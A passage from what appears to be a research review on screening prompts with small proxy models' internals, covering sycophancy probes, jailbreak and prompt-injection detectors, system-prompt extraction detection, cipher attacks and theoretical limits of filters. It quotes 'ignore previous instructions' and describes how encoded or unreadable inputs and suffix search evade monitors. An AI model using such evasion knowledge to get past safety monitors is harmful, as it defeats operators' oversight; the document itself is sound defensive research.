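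Deletion is also a weak test when a model is very confident and researchers measure the probability of its output. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "true" from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-probability changes by only 0.009. The log-odds change by 2.3, which researchers can calculate if the interface reports the probabilities of both answers.

For security use, Xu and colleagues set Sightline's threshold so that it misses about 1% of the values that an output used. Using each model's own attention, Sightline then correctly dismissed 44–66% of the unused values. They also tested it on a Qwen3-8B agent under attack, where it removed half of the unnecessary warning labels on the agent's actions. A rule that blocks risky actions with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attacks. However, the agent test did not involve a proxy, and none of the four models has more than about 8 billion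 parameters. The study therefore shows that small models can trace one another's outputs, but it did not test how well they trace those of a much larger or truly closed model.

### Does a sycophancy probe transfer?

In a test of sycophancy, the researcher already knows that the user's opinion is the part of the prompt that matters, and checks whether the target gives in to it. Alpman and Altun tested this on four Qwen and Gemma models with 32 disputed claims, using 300 prompts for training and 300 prompts with different claims for testing.

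Transfer was much worse than for input labels. Logistic probes fell from an AUROC of 0.82 for self-probes to 0.62 after transfer, keeping only about 39% of the self-probes' advantage over guessing. Mean-shift probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71, keeping about 74%.

A transferred probe can fail because the models give in on different prompts, or because the probe's direction no longer fits after the rotation. To separate the two, Alpman and Altun added an intermediate step. They left the probe on the source model's activations, where its direction is certainly right, but scored it against the target's behaviour. Any drop from the self-probe to this step comes from differences in behaviour, and any further drop after transfer comes from the direction. (This works for averages over all pairs, because each model serves as source and target equally often.)

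| Prompts | Probe | Self-probe | Source's activations, target's behaviour | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 |
| All | Mean-shift | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 |
| User contradicts both models | Logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 |
| User contradicts both models | Mean-shift | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 |

Across all prompts, differences in behaviour account for 64% of the logistic probe's loss and 31% of the mean-shift probe's. These shares are rough estimates, especially for mean-shift probes, where the 95% interval for the effect of behaviour includes zero.

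The clearest result comes from prompts in which the user contradicts the answer both models would have given, so either could give in. The two models behaved the same way on only 70% of these prompts. The mean-shift probe lost 0.115, and 98% of that loss came from differences in the models' behaviour. The probe's direction was almost unaffected by the rotation, but it predicted what the source model would do rather than what the target would do. The logistic probe had a further loss of about the same size from its direction and ended close to chance.

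A better map between models could recover only the part of the loss that comes from the direction. Recovering the rest requires observing the target, and Alpman and Altun conclude that behavioural tasks still need labels from it. Those labels would also allow proxy reading, which the experiment did not test. Proxy reading could work only if the proxy's activations distinguish prompts on which the target gives in from those on which it doesn't.

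## Can a small model's activations screen harmful prompts and injected instructions for a larger one?

A small model can often detect that a prompt is harmful or contains an injected instruction, regardless of which larger model will answer it. It is much less reliable at predicting whether the attack will work on that larger model.

### Recognising an attack and predicting its success

Whether a prompt is an attack is an input label, so a proxy can learn it from labelled texts without access to the target. The attack's success is a behaviour label because it depends on how a particular target was trained.

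Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested 35 *jailbreaking* methods on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. These methods reword a request so that a model trained to refuse it complies, and the test applied them to 300 harmful requests. The most effective method for Llama-3.2-3B worked on 14% of requests, while the most effective for Ministral-8B worked on more than 90%. Across the five models, four different methods ranked first. A proxy's reaction to a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of how another model will react, even one of similar size.

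Whether an attack will succeed is hard to predict even from the target's own activations. Kirch and colleagues trained self-probes on the last token of each prompt, using data in which half the attacks had worked. When the test attacks used the same methods as the training attacks, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. They then tested the probes on attack methods left out of the training data, one method at a time. For four of the models, accuracy averaged between 41% and 64%, depending on the type of probe, which was often no better than guessing. For Ministral, which had no explicit safety training, it averaged 74–79%.

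Some of these failures may come from the threshold, because an unfamiliar attack method could raise or lower all the scores without changing their order. But an operator can't reset the threshold for an attack nobody has seen yet.

Detectors of injected instructions also recognize attacks better than they predict whether those attacks will succeed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a detector called BASIS that separated injected prompts from clean ones perfectly across six models. Among the injected prompts, however, its score separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained directly on success reached 0.953, so the target's activations did contain the information. A proxy would have to predict the target's behavior from its own activations instead.

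### A harmfulness probe as a stand-alone guard

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a detector of harmful prompts on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The detector is a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters, and its input is the activation of Llama's last layer at the last token of the prompt. They designed it to monitor prompts that Llama would answer, and did not test it with other models. But the labels describe the text, so an operator could run Llama only to compute activations and use the detector to screen prompts for a different model.

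The table compares the probe with *guard models*, which are separate language models trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. All scores are F1 scores, and the guard models' scores come from earlier papers.

| Detector | Model that must process the prompt | BeaverTails | AEGIS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 84.4 | 81.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8B | 71.8 | 76.8 |
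| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | – | 77.3 |
| BeaverDam | 7B | 89.9 | – |

The probe is about as accurate as the better guard models on AEGIS 2.0. The comparison on BeaverTails is looser because that benchmark is about whether replies are harmful. Khatri and colleagues also report an F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, but they used only its plainly worded prompts, not its jailbreaks, so this score is no evidence that the probe can detect disguised requests.

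They describe the probe as more than a thousand times smaller than the guard models. That is the right comparison when Llama has to process the prompt anyway. An operator who uses Llama as a proxy must also run its 8 billion parameters, which takes about as much compute as running a guard model of the same size. However, several probes can share the same activations, so adding one for a new kind of misuse takes almost no extra compute per prompt.

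### Detecting a shift of attention

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) used attention weights instead of activations to detect injected instructions. They noticed that when a document contains an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions", some attention heads attend less to the user's instruction and more to the document, which they called the distraction effect.

For each head, the method adds up the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the user's instruction, A(I), and to the data, A(D). In the public version of the code, the head's *focus score* is

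focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the instruction and 0.2 to the document, its focus is 0.75. If an injection swaps these shares, the head's focus falls to 0.25.

Most heads don't react this way, so the method first selects the ones that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, added a simple injected instruction to a copy of each, and kept a head only if

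mean(clean) − 4 × sd(clean) > mean(attacked) + 4 × sd(attacked)

where sd is the standard deviation. A head with a mean of 0.70 on clean sentences and 0.20 on attacked ones, and a standard deviation of 0.05 on both, passes because 0.50 is greater than 0.40. In Llama-3-8B, about 0.3% of heads passed. Averaging the scores of those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, a collection of injected and ordinary prompts, compared with 0.821 for averaging all the heads.

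Hung and colleagues tested whether prompt injections could be detected from a model's own attention, using five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. AUROCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 on deepset and at least 0.99 on a second benchmark, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest one. When the researchers asked the same small model whether a prompt was safe, its AUROC was about 0.5. These results support using proxies, because a model too small to give useful answers about a prompt's safety still had attention patterns that revealed the attack. The method can't be applied directly to a closed model, but a small open model could process the same prompt in its place.

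### Injections inside tool results

The early benchmarks used short prompts, but agents often read long emails, web pages or database records returned by their tools. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) repeated the test on the same five models with three sets of agent tasks. It also tried a variant, AttnDA, that uses every head and weights each one by the difference between its mean focus on attacked and clean prompts, divided by its variance. The table gives average AUROCs over the five models.

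| Test set | Attention Tracker, original head selection | Attention Tracker, trained on the same set | AttnDA, trained on the same set | AttnDA, trained on another set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.86–0.90 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.62–0.65 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82–0.86 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79–0.83 |

The original method did little better than guessing on AgentDojo, which simulates agents working with banking and office-chat tools. The focus scores of clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data barely lowered the focus score, but their data were much shorter than AgentDojo's tool results.

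Another difference, besides length, is that 42% of heads in Qwen2-1.5B paid relatively *more* attention to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo prompt contained an attack. Attention Tracker discards all such heads, while AttnDA can use them, which helps explain why AttnDA reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo figures are uncertain because they come from only 51 samples, but the 95% interval for AttnDA's 0.94 starts at about 0.84, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62.

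AttnDA's advantage mostly disappeared when its training data came from another benchmark. Probes on activations transferred even worse. Kawasaki and Lee's logistic regressions on the last layer's activations averaged 0.58 when tested on a different benchmark. That low score may partly reflect the choice of layer and training data, since Alpman and Altun's self-probes, which read a layer 60% of the way up, scored about 0.95 on deepset after training on a different set of injections. Either way, someone who wants a proxy to screen an agent's tool results should train it on similar tool results.

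Reading attention can also take a lot of memory. At 2,048 tokens, storing complete attention maps raised the 1.5B model's peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB, compared with 2.2 GB for the probe on activations. The method only needs the last token's attention, so a better implementation could avoid most of the increase.

Gupta and Tembey tested larger models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, with prompts that contained a task followed by external content such as a support ticket. Each model received 2,000 injected prompts, of which 800 worked on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They compared the successful attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts, and the failed attacks with the same 1,000. The table shows AUROCs for five detectors adapted to this prompt format.

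| Detector | What it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the last token's activation resembles those of injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts the model could put into words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the external content | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
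| Role Confusion | Whether external text resembles a system message internally | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the model has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that obvious injections are easy for a model to recognise and reject, while subtle ones may go unrecognised and succeed. Attention Tracker was better at detecting attacks that succeeded, perhaps because a model has to use the injected text to follow it.

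The exposure probe doesn't fully fit this account, because it did better on successful attacks even though its training labels recorded only whether an injection was present. The successful attacks may also have differed in wording or length. Some, including 234 of Gemma's 569, were versions that the researchers had strengthened after the originals failed.

This is a problem for proxy reading because a proxy's attention shows whether the injection distracted the proxy. Attention Tracker's score of 0.949 on attacks that worked on Qwen may therefore not carry over to attacks that work on another model, which Gupta and Tembey did not test. A probe that detects whether an injection is present is easier to use on a proxy, but if their explanation is right, it will tend to miss the subtle attacks that are most likely to work.

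### Transferring a detector from 4 to 109 billion parameters

*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) tested transfer across a wider range of model sizes. Its detector, LeakGauge, is designed to detect queries that try to extract a model's confidential system prompt. It uses output probabilities and needs no access to activations.

LeakGauge adds a sentence to the end of the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt". The model processes this sentence without generating anything, and LeakGauge records how probable each token of the sentence was, given everything before it:

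ℓ(t) = log P(token t | input and the sentence's earlier tokens)

A small neural network with one hidden layer then turns this list of log-probabilities into a risk score. Replacing the sentence with one about planning a weekend trip lowered AUROC by 0.178 on average when both the attacks and the system prompts were new.

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by training the small network on one model's log-probabilities and applying it unchanged to another's. The table shows some results for models of 4 to 109 billion parameters.

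| Trained on | Applied to | Transferred AUROC | Self-trained AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | 0.874 | 0.875 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.910 | 0.950 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.873 | 0.986 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 0.727 | 0.943 | 51% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.962 | 0.986 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B | 0.512 | 0.952 | 3% |

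Detectors transferred fairly well between models of different sizes in the same generation, but those from the same family did not always transfer best. The detector from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did better on Llama-3.1-70B than the one from Llama-3.1-8B did. No detector from another model scored above 0.64 on Qwen3-30B. Its mixture-of-experts design can't fully explain this, because the detector from Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.895 on Qwen3.5-35B, which is also a mixture of experts.

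Differences in how models split text into tokens probably add some error. LeakGauge matches the added sentence's tokens by position, cuts off extra tokens and fills gaps with a fixed value, so the same position in the network's input may correspond to different words in two models.

These tests are a form of probe transfer, because the target still processes every query. They require the target's probabilities for a sentence that the operator chooses, which open serving software provides but most closed interfaces don't. For a closed target, an operator could instead run the whole detector on a small open model. Zhang and colleagues' main experiment suggests this would work well. On new attacks and new system prompts, LeakGauge scored 0.975 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.991 with Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Both models had to recognise the same kind of query, and Kimi-K3 scored only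 0.016 higher despite being 350 times larger.

### Are text classifiers good enough?

An alternative that needs much less compute is to train a classifier on the text itself. Alpman and Altun compared two such classifiers with their transferred probes, which read activations in models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. One classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that appear in few documents. The other uses MiniLM, a small network that turns text into a vector.

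| Test | TF-IDF | MiniLM | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBB-Behaviors (harmful requests) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| XSTest | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| deepset, after training on other injections | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

When the test prompts resembled the training prompts, both text classifiers, TF-IDF and MiniLM, scored 0.996 on injections, which left activations little room to improve on them. The classifiers did much worse when the wording changed. On 100 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, TF-IDF falsely flagged 22% and MiniLM 43%, while Alpman and Altun's transferred probe flagged none. Adding 100 harmless words to an attack lowered MiniLM's recall by 84 percentage points and the probe's by 3.

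The text classifiers scored higher than the probes in some comparisons. On injections in Turkish, MiniLM scored 0.97 and the probes 0.96. On documents of about 4,000 tokens with injected instructions, TF-IDF scored 0.84 and the transferred probes only 0.72 to 0.76. Self-probes trained on short prompts scored 0.77 on these documents, so the change of model can't explain most of the gap between the transferred probes and TF-IDF.

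Larger text classifiers narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues compared several detectors of system-prompt theft, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target model. They trained or configured each detector on one set of attacks and tested it on another.

| Detector | Signal | AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms | Added time | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2 | Text | 0.927 | 85.4% | 5 ms | 86 million |
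| PIGuard | Text | 0.961 | 87.2% | 1 ms | 184 million |
| Attention Tracker | Attention | 0.985 | 93.1% | 46 ms | 8 billion |
| I'vDtL | Internal activations | 0.995 | 94.7% | 71 ms | 8 billion |
| LeakGauge | Output probabilities | 0.996 | 96.3% | 10 ms | Under 500 |

The serving software did not expose attention or activations, so the researchers ran Attention Tracker and I'vDtL on a second copy of Llama. These two rows therefore roughly indicate how much delay an 8-billion-parameter proxy would add to each request. The two methods missed 5.3% to 6.9% of attacks, compared with 12.8% for PIGuard, but added about 44 to 68 times as much delay. The extra delay may be acceptable for a chatbot that takes seconds to reply.

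### Probes on the target itself

A company that runs the target model can screen prompts using that model's own activations instead of running a second model. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared both options at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Some detectors used the activations of a large Claude model, and others were smaller models from the same family, fully retrained as classifiers. The costs below are relative to running the large model, and those marked "about" are illustrative because the true figures are confidential.

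| Detector | Added cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | about 0.1% | Below the smallest separate model, which cost 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | about 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Large model with its last layer retrained | about 4% | Similar to a separate model costing 25% |

Both linear probes use the same weights and differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. Suppose ten consecutive dangerous tokens score 0.9 in a prompt whose other 990 tokens score 0.1. The plain average is 0.108, barely above a harmless prompt's 0.1. The moving average is updated at each token to half its old value plus half the new score, so it climbs to almost 0.9 by the tenth dangerous token. The detector reports the moving average's highest value.

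Like a proxy, the smaller models in this study are small relatives of the target that process the same prompt. But they were fully retrained, and a linear probe on a small model with fixed weights would probably do worse. Cunningham and colleagues point out that training small models on far more data could give them the advantage.

At Google, Kramár and colleagues found that how a probe combines tokens can determine whether it works at all on long prompts. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Gemini models instructed to classify each prompt. The long prompts were up to about a million tokens long and contained an attack hidden in computer code.

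| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long prompts | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, attacks rewritten by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Best-supported probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
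| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Flash-Lite, the smallest of the prompted models, missed more than half of the attacks in long prompts. The better probe caught nearly all of them, although it was trained only on short prompts. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten attacks to work the harmful request into a story, the probe missed twice as many as Flash did.

Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining prompts to Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It did best when about 8% of prompts went to Flash. The uncertainty in these comparisons is large.

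### When attacks are rare

Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack when they set their thresholds, because real attacks are very rare. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a detector that catches 80% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 80 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests.

| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
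| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 |

The detector raises 10,079 alerts, of which 80 are real, or about one in 126. Blocking every flagged request would turn away about 125 harmless ones for each attack stopped. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% at the same recall would leave 80 real alerts among 1,080, or about one in 13. Few of the studies above report recall at such low false-alarm rates. One exception is Cunningham and colleagues, whose accuracy measure covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

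A detector with one real alert in 126 can still be useful if a stronger one checks what it flags. Suppose the second detector confirms 90% of the real attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless requests. The 10,079 alerts shrink to 572, of which 72 are real, and the expensive detector has to process only about 1% of traffic. This is probably the best use for a proxy, because the first stage needs high recall more than it needs precision. Its cost is also easy to estimate:

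total cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

If the second stage uses as much compute per request as the target model and receives 5% of requests, the two stages together use 5.1% of the target's compute when the first stage uses 0.1%, and 7% when the first stage is a proxy model that uses 2%.

The weakness of this design is that attacks the first stage misses never reach the second. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to search for prompts that reliably get past the weaker detector, but they did not test their own detectors against such attackers. Alpman and Altun ran a small test in which an attacker had 20 attempts to find a suffix that lowered a probe's score. A self-probe still caught 83% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a transferred probe caught 50%. Averaging transferred probes from four layers raised that to 64%.

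A proxy with public weights may be more exposed than either, because an attacker who learns which model it is can download it and practise attacks on it without limit. The attacker would still have to guess the probe's weights, which the operator can keep secret. Some prompts get past a proxy without any such practice because the proxy cannot interpret them.

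## What does a proxy miss when only the larger model understands the input?

A probe can use only what the proxy has computed. Suppose a company's assistant handles email in Finnish, but the proxy was trained on almost no Finnish. The target understands that one email contains an instruction for the assistant and another is an ordinary complaint. The proxy's activations may record that both are in Finnish and that one is longer, but not what either means. No probe on those activations can separate the two emails by meaning, however many labelled examples it learns from.

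This puts a ceiling on recall. Let u be the share of attacks that the target understands and the proxy doesn't, r the proxy's recall on the other attacks, and f its false-alarm rate. Overall recall is then

(1 − u)r + uf

The second term assumes that the proxy flags attacks it can't read at about the same rate as harmless input. With u = 0.3, r = 0.95 and f = 0.01, recall is 0.665 + 0.003 = 0.668. A perfect probe, with r = 1, would raise recall only to 0.703.

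Ordinary testing can miss the problem. With u = 0.02, recall is 0.931 instead of 0.95, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in a test with a few hundred attacks. But u depends on the attackers as well as on the two models. If attackers notice which inputs get through, they will send more of them, which raises u, and recall falls towards f as u approaches 1.

Attacks that neither model understands don't count towards u, since the target can't follow an instruction it can't read. The formula therefore matters only if the target understands more than the proxy. It sometimes does, even within one model family. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a larger Claude model could read encoded requests that a smaller one could not.

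A gap can appear even when the input isn't encoded. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a text-only guard placed in front of a target that also accepts another kind of input. The guard had blocked 100 harmful requests as text, but it blocked none of them when they arrived in the form that only the target could read. A guard that could read both forms blocked 99. In another test, the text-only guard gave the same output for 300 inputs in the unreadable form, ranging from plainly harmful to plainly innocuous, so its decisions carried no information. However, the target itself refused most of the harmful requests, so most attacks that the guard missed still failed.

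### Probes on models that have learned a cipher

The cleanest measurement of such a gap compares one model before and after it learns to understand a new kind of input. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect conversations about causing biological harm. They then used ordinary chat conversations to fine-tune the model to understand five ciphers, and applied the original probes without retraining them.

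| Input | Can the model read it? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Yes | 0.999 |
| Five ciphers, before fine-tuning | No | 0.57–0.67 |
| Five ciphers, after fine-tuning | Yes | 0.96–0.99 |

The ranges cover four kinds of probe, and the plain-text figure is for the kind He and colleagues designed. The probes stayed the same, so the rise must come from the change in the model. The scores before fine-tuning were slightly above 0.5, perhaps because superficial properties such as length survive encoding.

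These probes read the target's own activations, so their high scores are evidence for self-probes. A separate proxy that hasn't learned the cipher is like the original Llama. A probe on its activations would probably reach an AUROC of around 0.6, even if the target understood every message.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports a similar test on a larger model. It introduces CIFR, a benchmark for companies that need to monitor the models their customers fine-tune. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B, some on ordinary datasets and seven on different ciphers. They trained one linear probe on several copies' activations at the last token of the input, then tested it on new prompts. The probe's training data did not include three of the seven ciphers.

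They compared the probe with three other monitors: the fine-tuned model itself, which they asked whether the input was safe; a separate Claude model, which they told to watch for encoded messages; and an ordinary moderation filter. The table groups the ciphers by whether the encoded text looks encoded.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught, five ciphers that look encoded | Harmful prompts caught, two that look like ordinary text | Accuracy on copies fine-tuned for ordinary uses |
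|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the target | 96.8–100% | 99.3–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Target asked about the input | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4–88.5% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Separate Claude model | 100% | 45.8–80.7% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Moderation filter | 0% | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |

The Claude monitor is the closest of these to a proxy, although it gave a verdict in words instead of activations. It was probably at least as capable overall as the 70B target, but it had never learned the ciphers. A larger proxy can therefore miss what a smaller target understands if the target has had special training.

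The probe's near-perfect scores may not show that it detected harm, because every encoded prompt in the test was harmful. The probe could have scored well by detecting that the input was encoded, or that the model had learned a cipher. This could explain why a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers but improved sharply when a single family of ciphers was added to its training data.

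The probes in He et al. had no such training on the ciphers and still did well. The difference may come partly from the measure, because AUROC doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, and partly from the training data, which already included some disguised requests. Their result is better evidence that a probe can detect harmful meaning, since near-chance scores before fine-tuning show that the probes could not identify harmful requests from the encoding alone.

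The two studies also differ in what they imply about small models. The CIFR researchers chose a 70B target because Llama-3.1-8B reasoned too poorly in cipher to answer questions well. But after fine-tuning, the same 8B model understood enough for a probe to identify a message's topic. Recognising a request apparently takes less ability than fulfilling it. A company that still holds a customer's fine-tuning data might therefore be able to close much of the gap in understanding by training a small proxy on the same data, though neither study tried this.

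### Languages, long documents and specialist subjects

Harmless differences in ability can produce the same blind spot. In one test, He and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B using only English conversations. Its AUROC was 0.9988 on English and 0.9966 on other languages, while a probe trained on a mixture of languages reached 0.9974 on those other languages. The 8B model read the text and the labels depended only on the text, so the result is directly relevant to proxy reading. However, the researchers pooled all the other languages, so a failure on a rare one would hardly affect the combined score.

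Alpman and Altun's transferred probes, trained on English prompts, did almost as well on Turkish injections as self-probes (0.96 against 0.98). But the targets, two Gemma models, read the Turkish themselves, so the models that supplied the probes never had to understand it. Another Gemma model also translated the text into Turkish, which may have made it easier for the targets to read than text written by Turkish speakers.

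The transferred probes did much worse on documents of about 4,000 tokens, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.76. Alpman and Altun had trained them on prompts of at most 448 tokens and could not establish the cause. A lack of understanding probably doesn't explain the drop, because word counts alone did better and self-probes did almost as badly. The signal may have faded by the last token, where these probes read it. A proxy with a shorter context window than the target's could also miss part of a long document.

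The most direct evidence on proxy size comes from specialist subjects. He et al. trained probes on three sizes of Qwen3 to separate requests about chemical weapons from legitimate scientific questions. They scored the probes by AUROC, computed only over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. The softmax probe gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, while the newer probe averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token stretches, so a single alarming word has less influence on it.

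| Model that reads the prompt | Softmax probe | Newer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.636 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.667 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.706 | 0.805 |

Larger models did better, but quadrupling the size added only 0.043 with the newer probe, while changing the probe on the 8B model added 0.126. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.817 with the newer probe, slightly above the 32B Qwen model. On this task, an operator would probably gain more from trying several small models and probe designs than from using a larger model in the same family. The requests were in plain language, so the experiment does not show how size affects inputs whose harm is apparent only after several steps of specialist reasoning.

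### Theoretical limits of weak filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no fast filter can protect every possible model. Their main theorem rests on four conditions:

- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set number of steps to solve, one after another, so extra parallel hardware doesn't help. Cryptographers widely believe that they exist, but have not proved it.
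- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its designers may send the model test prompts while building the filter, but the filter has no full access to the model's architecture and weights during use.
- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- The model can be one that the researchers construct for the proof.

Under these conditions, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. Only the model runs long enough to work out what a prompt means. The harmful prompts take about as long to create as innocent ones.

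A small proxy that reads each prompt once fits the theorem's description of a filter fairly well. But the theorem establishes only that a vulnerable model exists, not that Claude or Gemini is vulnerable, and it gives no estimate of u for a real proxy and target. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them.

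They conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety, which is a reason to read the target's internals, but their theorem doesn't show that reading them would succeed. A target that reasons at length before answering may compute a prompt's meaning only after it starts writing, so a self-probe on the last token of the prompt would miss that meaning too.

### What each remedy costs

One remedy is to treat unreadable input as suspicious. If the proxy flags a share g of the attacks it can't read, recall becomes (1 − u)r + ug. In the opening example, g = 0.9 would raise recall from 0.668 to 0.935. False alarms would also increase, because some harmless input is hard for a small model to read, such as text in a rare language or an unusual data format. If 2% of harmless traffic is unreadable and the proxy flags 90% of that, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 2.8%, or from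 10,000 to 27,800 alarms per million harmless requests. Sending the flagged requests to a stronger detector would disrupt users less than blocking them.

This remedy fails when the proxy doesn't detect that it has missed something. The Claude monitor in the CIFR study had instructions to flag encoded messages and to treat doubtful cases as unsafe, yet for the two ciphers that look like ordinary text, it caught only 46% of the harmful prompts in one and 81% in the other. None of these studies measured how well a small model's activations distinguish text it understands from text it doesn't, so g is unknown for a real proxy.

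A larger proxy should understand more, but it also takes more compute. A proxy with a twentieth of the target's parameters adds about 5% to the target's compute, while one with a third adds about 33%. The Qwen3 results suggest that a larger proxy helps modestly on specialist text. None of these studies measured how u changes with the proxy's size on encoded or otherwise difficult input. A larger proxy also may not help if the target learned to read the input through special training.

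Checking the target's reply can reveal an attack that the prompt concealed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems for protecting Anthropic's Claude models. The oldest had one classifier for prompts and another that saw only replies. The next used a single classifier that read the prompt together with the reply as the target wrote it. Testers looked for attacks that worked across eight dangerous questions, and the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five.

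| System | Compute, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| The same approach with a cheaper first stage | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe on the target, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

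Reading the prompt and reply together took 50% more compute and roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the counts are small and the two systems guarded different Claude models. Part of the saving in the third row comes from newer models and more efficient software.

The classifiers in this comparison were language models that Anthropic had fully retrained for the task, so the study does not show how well a linear probe on a small proxy would do with the same replies. A proxy would have to process the reply as well as the prompt, and it might not understand the reply either. There is also no general guarantee that any filter can judge replies. Another theorem by Ball and colleagues describes models whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can recognise, even one that runs for longer than the model. The theorem assumes a model built to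 deceive and a kind of harm that is hard to judge from the text.

Reading the larger model's internal signals directly removes the difference in understanding and adds almost no computation. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, running a separate 4-billion-parameter Gemma takes about 21,000 times as much computation as a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B. Their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of successful attacks in a collection of roughly 7,000 exchanges, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It almost matched a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5, but wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests.

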